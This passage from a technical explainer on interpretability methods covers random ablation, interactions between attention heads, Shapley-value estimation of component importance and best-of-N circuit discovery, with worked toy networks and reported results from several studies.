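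The exact list of heads was much less stable. With 100 evaluations, only a third of the top five heads matched the top five found by removing heads one at a time. With 300, just over half matched. Much of the disagreement was over heads that made little difference. Two heads alone accounted for a drop of 35 points, and earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

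Bair and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the important heads and removing most of the others, and the model did poorly. The important heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient. The search finds heads whose removal disrupts a behaviour, but a researcher would still have to find the rest of the circuit.

### Recovering interactions

The methods so far give each component a single number, but we can use the same random ablations to estimate how much one component's effect depends on another. In the three-component network with a fair coin, keeping A raises the average score by 0.5 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present. The difference, −0.5, is the interaction between A and B, and it is negative because either can replace the other. The interaction between A and C is +0.5, because A is useful only with C. These interactions describe the network's structure much better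 than the individual scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

Interactions also occur in trained models. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and compared each pair's joint effect with the sum of the two heads' separate effects. On sentences that test for gender bias, the joint effect was clearly larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

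They then looked for the set of heads that changed the bias most when patched together. A typical prompt was "The technician told the customer that she", with "he" in the corrupted version, and the score measured how far patching shifted the model away from the stereotyped continuation. Their method learns a mask for each head, like the searches described earlier, but adds a penalty on values near 0.5, so that the final rounding to 0 or 1 changes little. For GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, the results were:

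| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Highest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy, one head added at a time | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The learned mask did nearly as well as the greedy search in less than a two-hundredth of the time. Choosing the heads with the highest individual effects, which ignores interactions between heads, was only slightly worse in this model.

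Choosing heads by their separate effects was a far greater disadvantage in Llama-3.2-1B. On the same sentences, patching the top 10% of heads chosen this way scored 0.450, but patching the top 40% scored only 0.366. With the learned mask, the score rose from 0.366 to 2.449 over the same range. Unless many of the added heads had harmful separate effects, interactions must explain the decline in the first method's score. However, the score is a ratio with no upper limit, so a few extreme values could have inflated the 2.449.

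Yan and colleagues' method takes interactions into account but returns only a set of heads, without showing which of them interact. SPEX and ProxySPEX estimate the interactions themselves. Both assume that few interactions matter, because there are too many possible interactions to measure them all.

SPEX uses a technique from signal processing, the sparse Fourier transform, to find the few large interactions without listing all the possible ones. According to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, it needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. They noticed that when a large group of features interacted strongly, smaller groups within it usually did too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of runs by a factor of about ten:

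1. Remove random groups of features and record the model's output.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the list of features that remain. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Calculate the interactions exactly from the trees, which needs no further runs of the language model, and keep the largest.

Trees are good at this because they build up interactions in stages. A tree may first split the runs by whether head A is present and then split only the runs without A by whether B is present.

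Most of the experiments used words or parts of images as the features, but Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and tried to remove as many heads as possible without losing accuracy on history questions. The heads that ProxySPEX kept gave higher accuracy on new questions than those chosen by Lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones.

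Bair and colleagues, by contrast, found that they could ignore interactions. Lasso with 300 evaluations of the whole model found five heads whose removal cut maths accuracy by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 for ProxySPEX with 500. But they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget and restricted it to three layers that happened to include the two most important heads. The two studies also had different aims. Finding a few heads that a model can't do without depends mostly on large separate effects, but interactions matter more when the aim is to keep a model working after removing many heads, because that depends on which heads can replace each other.

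ProxySPEX can fail when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it, and Butler and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The six-component XOR network from earlier is an extreme case. If we keep each component with probability 1/2, exactly a quarter of the subsets reproduce the network's output, and that fraction is the same with or without any given component. Every component's average effect is therefore zero. Interactions between two components are also zero, and the only nonzero ones are among {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. A tree that chooses one split at a time can't find a first split that improves its predictions.

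### Does heavy ablation break the network?

Removing many components at once may put the network into states it never enters on real text, and we might learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally works. Shah and colleagues accept that setting components to zero pushes the network away from its normal states.

Bair and colleagues, for example, found heads in several models whose removal damaged almost every ability. When they removed one such head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model repeated a single sentence on maths problems and answered every question in one programming test with a function that checks for prime numbers. The model's maths accuracy fell by 81 points, but calling this a maths head would be misleading. To exclude such heads from their results, they also tested each model on unrelated tasks. This is a good safeguard against general damage, though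 it can't detect an unnatural state that affects only one task.

Researchers can patch components instead of setting them to zero, as Kramár and colleagues did. But mixing a random group of patched values with values from the original prompt may still produce a combination that never occurs in a normal run.

Kramár and colleagues removed only 1% to 3% of components at a time, and Shah and colleagues removed 5% to 10%. Removing so few keeps the network closer to normal, but makes it harder to detect backups. If three heads can replace one another and we remove 5% of the heads at random, all three are missing in only about one run in 8,000.

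Shah and colleagues reply that COAR aims only to predict what happens under ablation, and its accuracy on new ablations shows how well it does this. This is a sound defence of the predictions, but a claim about what a component does in the intact network needs other evidence, such as the earlier finding that the two maths heads attend to the numbers in a sum.

The objection that removing random groups disturbs the network too much also applies to faithfulness scores, the usual test of a circuit. Testing the 26-head IOI circuit means ablating the other 118 heads, 82% of the total, which is far more than most of these studies removed. Weights estimated by removing 5% of the components may also poorly predict which components can work without the rest.

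## What does averaging over random orderings of components add?

The estimates we get from removing random groups depend on how many components we remove at a time. Random orderings don't require us to choose that number. We start with everything ablated and restore the components one at a time, so each component is restored after only a few others in some orderings and after many in others. Its average marginal contribution over all possible orderings is its Shapley value.

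### Dividing up the score

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are components and the winnings are the network's score. For component i in a network of n components:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that doesn't include i

v(S) is the score when only the components in S are kept, |S| is the number of components in S, and n! is the number of possible orderings, 1 × 2 × … × n. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the components in S come before i, since those can be arranged in |S|! ways and the ones after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. We can therefore write the same value as an average over orderings:

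φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)], summed over every ordering, where Pᵢ is the set of components before i

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the full network's score minus the fully ablated network's score.
- Symmetry: two components that contribute equally to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a component that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
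- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) adapts the proof to neural networks. The proof splits the score into simple pieces. In the three-component network, where the behaviour needs C together with A or B, the score is 1 if A and C are present, plus 1 if B and C are present, minus 1 if all three are present (to avoid counting the behaviour twice). The first three axioms require the components in each piece to share it equally, and linearity requires each component's value to be the sum of its shares. The only possible values are therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for A, the same for B, and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 for C.

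### All six orderings

Going through the orderings gives the same result:

| Order of restoration | Score at the start and after each step | Component credited |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | C |
| A, C, B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | C |
| B, A, C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | C |
| B, C, A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | C |
| C, A, B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | A |
| C, B, A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orderings, and A and B each get it in one. Ablating A or B alone has no effect on the full network, but both have a positive Shapley value.

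These are also the values we got earlier by averaging slopes from zero to full strength. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection, which dates from 1972. If we keep each component with probability q, the random-group estimate for A is q(1 − q), and its average over q from 0 to 1 is 1/6. A Shapley value is therefore the average of the random-group estimates over all ablation rates, weighted equally.

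Averaging over random orderings can reveal components that sampling at a single keep rate misses. In the six-component XOR network, every component had an average effect of zero when we kept random groups of half the components. The Shapley values can't all be zero, because they have to add up to 1. They are 1/3 for component 1, 1/6 for each of components 2 to 5, and 0 for component 6, the only useless one.

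### Estimating the values

GPT-2 small's 144 heads have more than 10²⁴⁹ orderings, too many to evaluate, so we draw m at random. For each ordering, we restore the components in turn and measure the score after each one. We then average each component's marginal contributions over the orderings.

One ordering of n components takes n + 1 evaluations and gives a marginal contribution for every component. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, each score is used twice, as the "after" for one component and the "before" for the next, which cuts the number of evaluations by about half. Running m orderings takes about m × n evaluations, so 100 orderings of 144 heads take about 14,400.

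If the score is only pass or fail, and adding a component never turns a pass into a fail, then each ordering has exactly one component that turns a fail into a pass. Binary search can find it in eight evaluations instead of 144. A component's Shapley value is the fraction of orderings in which it makes this change. But this method only identifies which components help the network pass the chosen threshold.

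### How many orderings are enough?

The estimate from m random orderings is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied it to Shapley values, and *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses it in this form. If a component's marginal contributions lie within a range of width r, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/r²). To keep this chance below δ, we need:

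m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If marginal contributions can range from −1 to 1, so r = 2, then an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires m to be at least 4 × ln(40) / 0.005, or about 2,950 orderings. For 144 heads, that is about 428,000 evaluations.

This guarantee covers one component. For all 144 estimates to be within 0.05 at the same time with 95% confidence, we can allow each a failure chance of 0.05/144, which raises the requirement to about 6,930 orderings. The number of orderings needed grows slowly with the number of components, but each ordering also gets longer.

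Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which contributions are split evenly between the two extremes. In the three-component network, A's contribution is 1 in a sixth of orderings and 0 in the rest, so it varies much less. Under the normal approximation, about 210 orderings would be enough for A and 340 for C.

An error of 0.05 may be far too large, because if a total score of 1 is divided among 144 heads, their average value is about 0.007. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.005 would take 100 times as many orderings, or about 295,000.

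### Skipping evaluations

Ghorbani and Zou made two changes to reduce the computation. They started with the full network and removed components instead of restoring them, which gives the same average because the reverse of a random ordering is also random. They also used early truncation, which means they stopped each ordering once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the contributions of the remaining components as zero. Removing a random 10% of the filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, destroyed its accuracy, so truncation avoided about 90% of the evaluations.

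The algorithm also stops measuring a component once it is clearly inside or outside the group being sought, such as the 100 most valuable components, because a more accurate value is then unnecessary. The idea comes from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each component is a machine and each marginal contribution is one play. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each component and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the 100th-highest estimate.

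They calculated the intervals with an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes account of how much the contributions have varied so far. A component whose contributions are nearly constant therefore needs fewer samples. They set the width of the range to 1 on the grounds that removing a filter can't change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points in either direction. But a range from −1 to 1 has a width of 2, so the intervals are narrower than the theory requires.

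On SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier with 2,976 filters, the bandit method needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Ghorbani and Zou describe this as about eleven times fewer forward passes. The saving in forward passes could be smaller, because measuring one component's contribution on its own takes two evaluations, while neighbouring components in a full ordering share an evaluation.

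Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, found that the best method for estimating every component's value may not be the best for finding the top components. To rank two components, we only need the difference between their values. If we measure both in similar conditions, much of the noise affects both equally and cancels when we subtract, which makes the ranking more reliable even though neither value becomes more accurate.

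### Choosing orderings that balance each other

A random sample of orderings can be unbalanced. For example, a component may come near the end too often, which gives too much weight to its effect in a nearly complete network. Antithetic sampling reduces this problem by pairing each ordering with its reverse, so that a component near the end of one is near the start of the other.

In the three-component network, this gives three pairs of orderings. C's average contribution is 1/2 in two of the pairs and 1 in the third. The variance of these averages is half that of averages over two independent orderings, so we need half as many orderings to estimate C's contribution equally well. For A, the variance falls by a fifth.

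Pairing an ordering with its reverse works only if a component's contributions in the two are negatively correlated. Suppose a component helps only when exactly one of two others is present. It then contributes only if it comes between those two in the ordering. If it does, it also comes between them in the reverse, so the reverse ordering adds no new information about its contribution.

Stratified sampling estimates a component's average contribution separately for each position in the ordering. In our example, A never contributes when it comes first, because C is missing, or last, because B is already there. Its contribution varies only in the middle position, so we should take most of our samples there. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation* proves that, with the right allocation of samples, stratified sampling is never less accurate than sampling whole orderings.

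We can also sample sets of components directly instead of orderings, and use each set's score to update the estimates for every component. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) combines this with stratification, which groups similar sets together. Its upper bound on the average squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, provided that scores vary by a limited amount within each group.

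Mitchell and colleagues tried to spread the orderings as evenly as possible, an approach called quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. One of their methods, kernel herding, measures the similarity of two orderings by how many pairs of components they place in the same order. The orderings ABC and ACB differ on one pair, while ABC and CBA differ on all three. At each step, the method generates some random orderings and keeps the one least like those it already has. Under certain conditions, the error with m orderings then shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

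Their other methods treat orderings as points on a high-dimensional sphere, where it is easier to space points evenly. These include Sobol permutations, based on a standard sequence of well-spread points, and orthogonal spherical codes. The new methods gave more accurate values than existing ones for the same number of evaluations. The tests measured the importance of a model's input features, not its internal components, so the improvement could be different in a transformer, where removing a few components can sharply change what the others do.

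### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou used truncation and the bandit method to estimate Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean and scored the network by its accuracy on random batches of ImageNet photos. They tested the results on separate photos.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
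| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 20 chosen at random | unchanged |

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Ranking filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, meant removing twice as many to do similar damage. For single classes, such as "zebra", removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing the filters that did the most damage individually.

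Removing components with negative values can also repair a model. A SqueezeNet model trained to classify gender from photos of faces correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% and raised average accuracy across four groups from 84.9% to 91.7%.

These results show that the values can identify small sets of components with large joint effects. Like the sets that Shah and colleagues removed, these sets are not necessarily circuits.

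The search took 21 hours on 100 machines, about as long as conductance took. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but 3,000 orderings with at most about 1,500 removals each would require at most about 4.5 million evaluations, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Each evaluation used 128 photos. The comparison with conductance is now out of date, because edge attribution patching needs only three passes per pair of prompts to score every edge in a model.

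### Shapley values for heads and experts

Transformers have far fewer attention heads than Inception-v3 has filters, so sampling orderings of heads is more practical. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, studied XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They trained it on English examples of a task, then used 512 examples in each language to find heads that reduced accuracy in that language. They stopped sampling a head once they were confident that its value was positive, and removed the heads that they were highly confident had negative values.

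On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose in all 15 languages. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, the method found no harmful heads in 7 of 13 languages, but accuracy in Chinese rose by 12 percentage points. The table compares some of these results with removing the same number of heads by other methods:

| Task and language | Heads removed | Original accuracy | Random removal | Gradient ranking | Shapley values |
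|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, English | 4 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Inference, Thai | 7 | 70.6% | 67.4% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| Inference, Chinese | 9 | 73.5% | 70.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 18 | 50.2% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The gradient ranking measured how sensitive the model was to each head, without distinguishing helpful heads from harmful ones. Shapley values have the advantage of a sign, which makes that distinction. But removing random heads also improved the Chinese labels by five points, so only part of the largest gain came from choosing the right heads. The method selected the same heads in three separate runs.

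Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same method to study grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, which also have 144 heads each. They estimated every head's value for 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. Related constructions often ended up in the same group. One group consisted mostly of rules about words like "ever", which usually need a negative context, but also included irregular past participles. Removing the ten most valuable heads for a construction caused large drops in accuracy, which they report were concentrated on constructions in the same group.

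Computing time rises quickly in larger models. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses two of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orderings of the 256 experts took almost nine days on one GPU.

With 1,000 orderings, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in each expert's estimated value at 0.086 with 95% confidence. The model's average accuracy was 87.8%, so the average expert's value is at most about 0.003. The errors are probably much smaller than the bound, but small differences between low-ranked experts may still be noise.

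The experts with the highest values were clearly important to the model's accuracy. Removing one expert in an early layer cut average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. On maths word problems, removing the 40 experts with the highest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy from about 65% to zero, while removing the 70 with the lowest values reduced accuracy by only 14%.

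The work from 2026 mostly adapts the method to particular architectures or reduces the number of players. *SHAPE* (2026) considers only groups of experts that the router actually uses together. This avoids many combinations that never occur in normal use, but it only approximates the standard Shapley value. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats whole layers as the components. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm to decide which filters to freeze when a network learns a new task, so that it doesn't forget the old ones.

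Sampling is unnecessary when there are few enough components to test every combination. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs by testing all eight combinations of original and corrupted inputs, then uses the shares to score edges in the IOI circuit. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact values for layers with fewer than eight neurons, which takes at most 128 evaluations, and uses antithetic pairs for wider layers.

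### How truncation changes the values

A truncated ordering does not measure how components behave when most of the network is missing. Held and Yang deliberately stopped each ordering when fewer than half of the heads remained, to favour each head's effect in a mostly complete network. In Ghorbani and Zou's search, most orderings of Inception-v3 ended with over 91% of the filters still in place.

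To see what difference this makes, suppose that A, B and C belong to a much larger network whose other components don't affect the behaviour. If we average only the contributions measured before the cutoff, we get:

| Stop when the fraction of components left falls to | A | C | C relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no truncation) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.92 | 5.5 times |
| 91% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 24 times |

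When removal stops with 91% of the components left, the Shapley values are close to the effects of removing each component alone, and the values for A and B are almost zero. Stopping this early therefore removes much of the reason to use Shapley values to look for backups.

Stopping the removals early can miss many small contributions that add up, although Ghorbani and Zou argue that little is lost because contributions are close to zero once the network has stopped working. They stopped when Inception-v3's accuracy fell below 20% (or 10%, according to another passage of their appendix), so up to 20 of its 74 points of accuracy were not credited to any filter.

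Held and Yang's choice is easier to defend because they wanted to improve a working model by removing a few heads, so its behaviour with nearly all heads removed was irrelevant. A lower cutoff, or none, is better for finding every route to a behaviour, although heavy ablation can put the network into unnatural states.

### How backups share the credit

Even without truncation, components that can replace one another get low values. Suppose the behaviour needs C and any one of k interchangeable backups. C gets the credit unless it comes before all the backups, so its value is k/(k + 1). Each backup gets 1/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/6 for two backups but only 0.009 for ten. A researcher who removed the components with the lowest values would remove all ten backups, and the behaviour would stop. The ten values add up to only 0.09, so she couldn't have predicted this from their total.

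Trained networks show some sign of this. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random filters during training. This network's Shapley values were closer to zero than the original's. In Mixtral, removing the single lowest-valued expert slightly improved accuracy on maths problems, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average.

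Sharing credit among components is reasonable if the aim is to divide up responsibility. If ten components do the same job, the axioms require that each get a tenth of the credit, and this small positive value is more informative than the zero we get from ablating each one alone. For finding a circuit, the individual contributions are more useful than their average. A's contributions are 0 in most orderings and 1 in a few, and a researcher who records which components were present each time can see that A matters when C is present and B is absent.

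### Equal values, different circuits

A component's Shapley value doesn't show which other components it works with. A second network could have the same Shapley values as the original but no backups or interactions, if A always added 1/6 to the score, B added 1/6 and C added 4/6, whatever else was present. Removing C would lower this network's score by two-thirds, but would lower the original's to zero. A and C form a complete circuit in the original, but would reach only 5/6 in the second network.

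Interactions can also cancel out in the average. Ghorbani and Zou say that Shapley values account for interactions, and give the example of two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent, but harm it when only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 with both or neither and 0 with just one. Whichever neuron we restore first lowers the score by 1, and the second raises it by 1. Each neuron comes first in half the orderings, so its average is zero, the same as for a neuron that does nothing.

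Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't reveal such dependence and show only what a component contributes, not how. They suggest also measuring interactions between pairs. This is feasible for GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it takes many more evaluations.

Accounting for interactions between pairs of components may not be enough. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates the Shapley value of each attention head by adding half of its interaction with each other head to its separate effect, ignoring larger groups. It applies this to the variety of the heads' attention patterns rather than to the model's performance on a task. In the three-component network, the same approximation would give 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 1 to C. These add up to twice the network's actual score, because the approximation counts the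 routes through A and B separately and leaves out the three-way term that corrects for their overlap.

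## Can random draws find a good circuit, or expose a bad one?

Shapley values average over many random draws. We can also keep only the best draw, which may be a good circuit, or the worst, which may show that a proposed circuit is wrong.

If one draw in ten succeeds, the chance that 29 independent draws all fail is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the number of draws N must satisfy:

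N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly 3/p.

| Chance that one draw succeeds | Draws needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 67 million | about 200 million |

The last row shows the chance that coin tosses keep all 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Drawing many candidates is practical only if each has a reasonable chance of success, so we need a better way to choose them than coin tosses.

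### Ten circuits for one question

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. Their method, best-of-N sampling, gets its candidates from paraphrases:

1. Ask another language model for nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every edge using EAP-IG (the averaged-gradient method from earlier), separately for the original question and each paraphrase.
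3. Build a circuit of a chosen size from the top-scoring edges in each of the ten lists.
4. Test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful.

Wu and Barez argue that edge scores based on gradients from one prompt are noisy and ignore how edges combine. The scores roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, but they aren't precise enough to pick a set that works together. Paraphrasing the prompt changes the scores slightly, which swaps some edges in or out, and one of the resulting sets may work much better than the others.

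Wu and Barez paraphrased the arithmetic prompts by reordering the numbers. For IOI, they used nine other IOI sentences, which aren't really paraphrases because they have different names.

The corrupted version of a multiple-choice question keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit should therefore include the edges that relate the question to the options, but not those that only handle a list of options.

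### Measuring faithfulness on one prompt

The usual faithfulness score divides by the difference between the model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts. For a single prompt this difference can be tiny, or even negative, and the result can be far above 1 or below 0. Wu and Barez therefore use normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|L_model − L_circuit| / |L_model − L_corrupted|, 1)

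L_model and L_circuit are the scores of the full model and the circuit on the original prompt, and L_corrupted is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. An NDF of 1 means the circuit matches the model's score exactly, while 0 means its error is at least as large as the effect of corrupting the prompt. A circuit score above the model's lowers the NDF as much as one equally far below it.

Here are three of their examples, all marketing questions. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

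| Model | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

NDF stays between 0 and 1, but it still depends on how much the corruption changes the model's score. The first circuit differs from the model by 0.14 and the third by 1.09, yet both have an NDF of zero.

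*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied the same fraction without capping it at 1. The most extreme values usually came from prompts where the corruption had little effect on the model. The fraction could also change erratically as a circuit grew. For one sentence, it was 0.267 with 31 edges (an NDF of 0.73) but rose to about 80 in a larger circuit (an NDF of 0). A high score on a single prompt can therefore be a coincidence.

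### How much best-of-N helps

Wu and Barez tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. The best of ten circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 with only 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total). Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. On the astronomy questions, these single-prompt circuits needed about 100,000 edges to beat edges chosen at random.

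Building one circuit from each edge's average score over all ten versions of the question worked no better than using the original question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of ten circuits reached an NDF of 0.4 with 5,000 edges, 0.3% of the total. The single-prompt method did not reach that NDF even with 300,000 edges.

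Best-of-N takes more computation than EAP-IG, but using that computation for more accurate gradients didn't help. On the astronomy questions, Best-of-N with nine paraphrases took an average of 132 seconds to find and test one circuit, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG with 20 steps. EAP-IG with 1,000 steps took 238 seconds and still gave poor circuits.

Adding paraphrases can't make the best score worse, because the earlier candidates remain. But each extra paraphrase helped less than the one before. Wu and Barez attribute this to overlap between the paraphrases, although we should expect it even without overlap. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 independent draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24.

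A researcher who wants circuits of many sizes has to test ten candidates for each size. Wu and Barez offer two shortcuts that reuse circuits found at other sizes and need no further runs of the model:

- Interpolated best-of-N (iBoN) takes the largest known circuit below the target size and fills it up with the top-scoring edges from the next larger one.
- BoN-CSM, which stands for "best-of-N with constraint-adaptive score matrix", pools the edges of all the known circuits. It gives priority to edges from the smallest circuits, then ranks edges from the same circuit by score.

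Both gave less faithful circuits than full best-of-N sampling, but clearly better ones than the single-prompt and averaging methods.

### Choosing and scoring on the same prompt

Wu and Barez choose the winning circuit by its score on the original prompt, then report that same score as the result. This may overstate how good the circuit is, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

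*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about AI systems that repeatedly test changes and keep the best, gives a formula for the size of the effect. If we leave out any error that all the candidates share, the winner's measured score is too high by an average of:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The best candidate exceeds the mean by κ standard deviations, where κ is 1.54 for ten candidates if scores follow a bell curve. If σ is 0.2 and h² is one half, the best candidate appears 0.31 better than the average one, but only half that advantage is real.

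Choosing the winner can still be the right decision, even though the estimate of its quality needs correcting. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the loss from a bad choice depends on which candidate we pick, not on that estimate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction that works even when the candidates' scores are related, as they would be for ten circuits tested on one question. Testing the winner on new data is simpler.

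It's less obvious what new data would mean for a circuit that explains only one prompt. Once we fix the prompt and its corrupted version, running the circuit again gives the same score, so there is no measurement error. If Wu and Barez claim only that some set of 5,000 edges comes close to the model's score on this prompt, the selection doesn't undermine that claim.

The winner's curse matters if we treat the score as evidence that the model uses this circuit. The circuit should then also do well under conditions not used to choose it, such as a different corrupted version of the same question. Wu and Barez don't report a test like this. A paraphrase would be a less reliable test, because Wu and colleagues found that a model can use different circuits for different sentence templates. A circuit might therefore fail on the paraphrase and still be right for the original.

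### Evidence that the winners aren't just lucky

Wu and Barez also built ten circuits from random edges and kept the best. On the astronomy questions, the best circuit's NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Choosing the best of ten therefore can't produce a score of 0.6 by itself. But small random circuits may all fail in much the same way, in which case choosing the best would raise the score very little.

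Two other variants are more informative because they start from a plausible circuit. One adds random noise to the edge scores, and the other replaces 10% or 30% of the circuit's edges at random. Each keeps the best of ten resulting circuits. On the astronomy questions, both could find small, faithful circuits, although paraphrases worked better. So some of the improvement comes from trying ten versions of a roughly correct circuit, regardless of how they are produced.

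Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of about 500 edges for IOI. One came from averaging over 1,000 sentences, one from a single sentence, and five from "paraphrases" of that sentence. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. This suggests that the circuits are variants of a common mechanism. But the shared edges can't explain why some circuits score higher than others, since all seven contain them. The overlap may also be partly due to Wu and Barez using the same scoring method on very similar sentences.

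They also removed each circuit and tested what remained of the model. The remainder did about as badly as a random circuit, which suggests that the removed edges were necessary. But this happened for every search method, including the ones that found unfaithful circuits, so the test doesn't distinguish the best methods from the rest.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on gender bias in GPT-2 small, which tends to continue sentences like "The doctor said that" with "he". Wu and Barez took 50 prompts with a strong bias, built ten circuits for each, and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then found gender-related features in each prompt's best and worst circuits using sparse autoencoders, which split a component's output into features that people can label. Setting the gender-related features from the best circuit to zero reduced the bias by 0.81 logits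 on average, compared with 0.23 for those from the worst.

Wu and Barez did not use the reduction in bias to choose the circuits, so it is good evidence that NDF measures something useful. But the practical effect was small. The gap between the probabilities of the two genders started at 54 percentage points and fell by only 6 points with the best circuits and 1 with the worst. They compared the best circuit with the worst, so we can't tell from this result how much the best of ten improves on the circuit from the original prompt.

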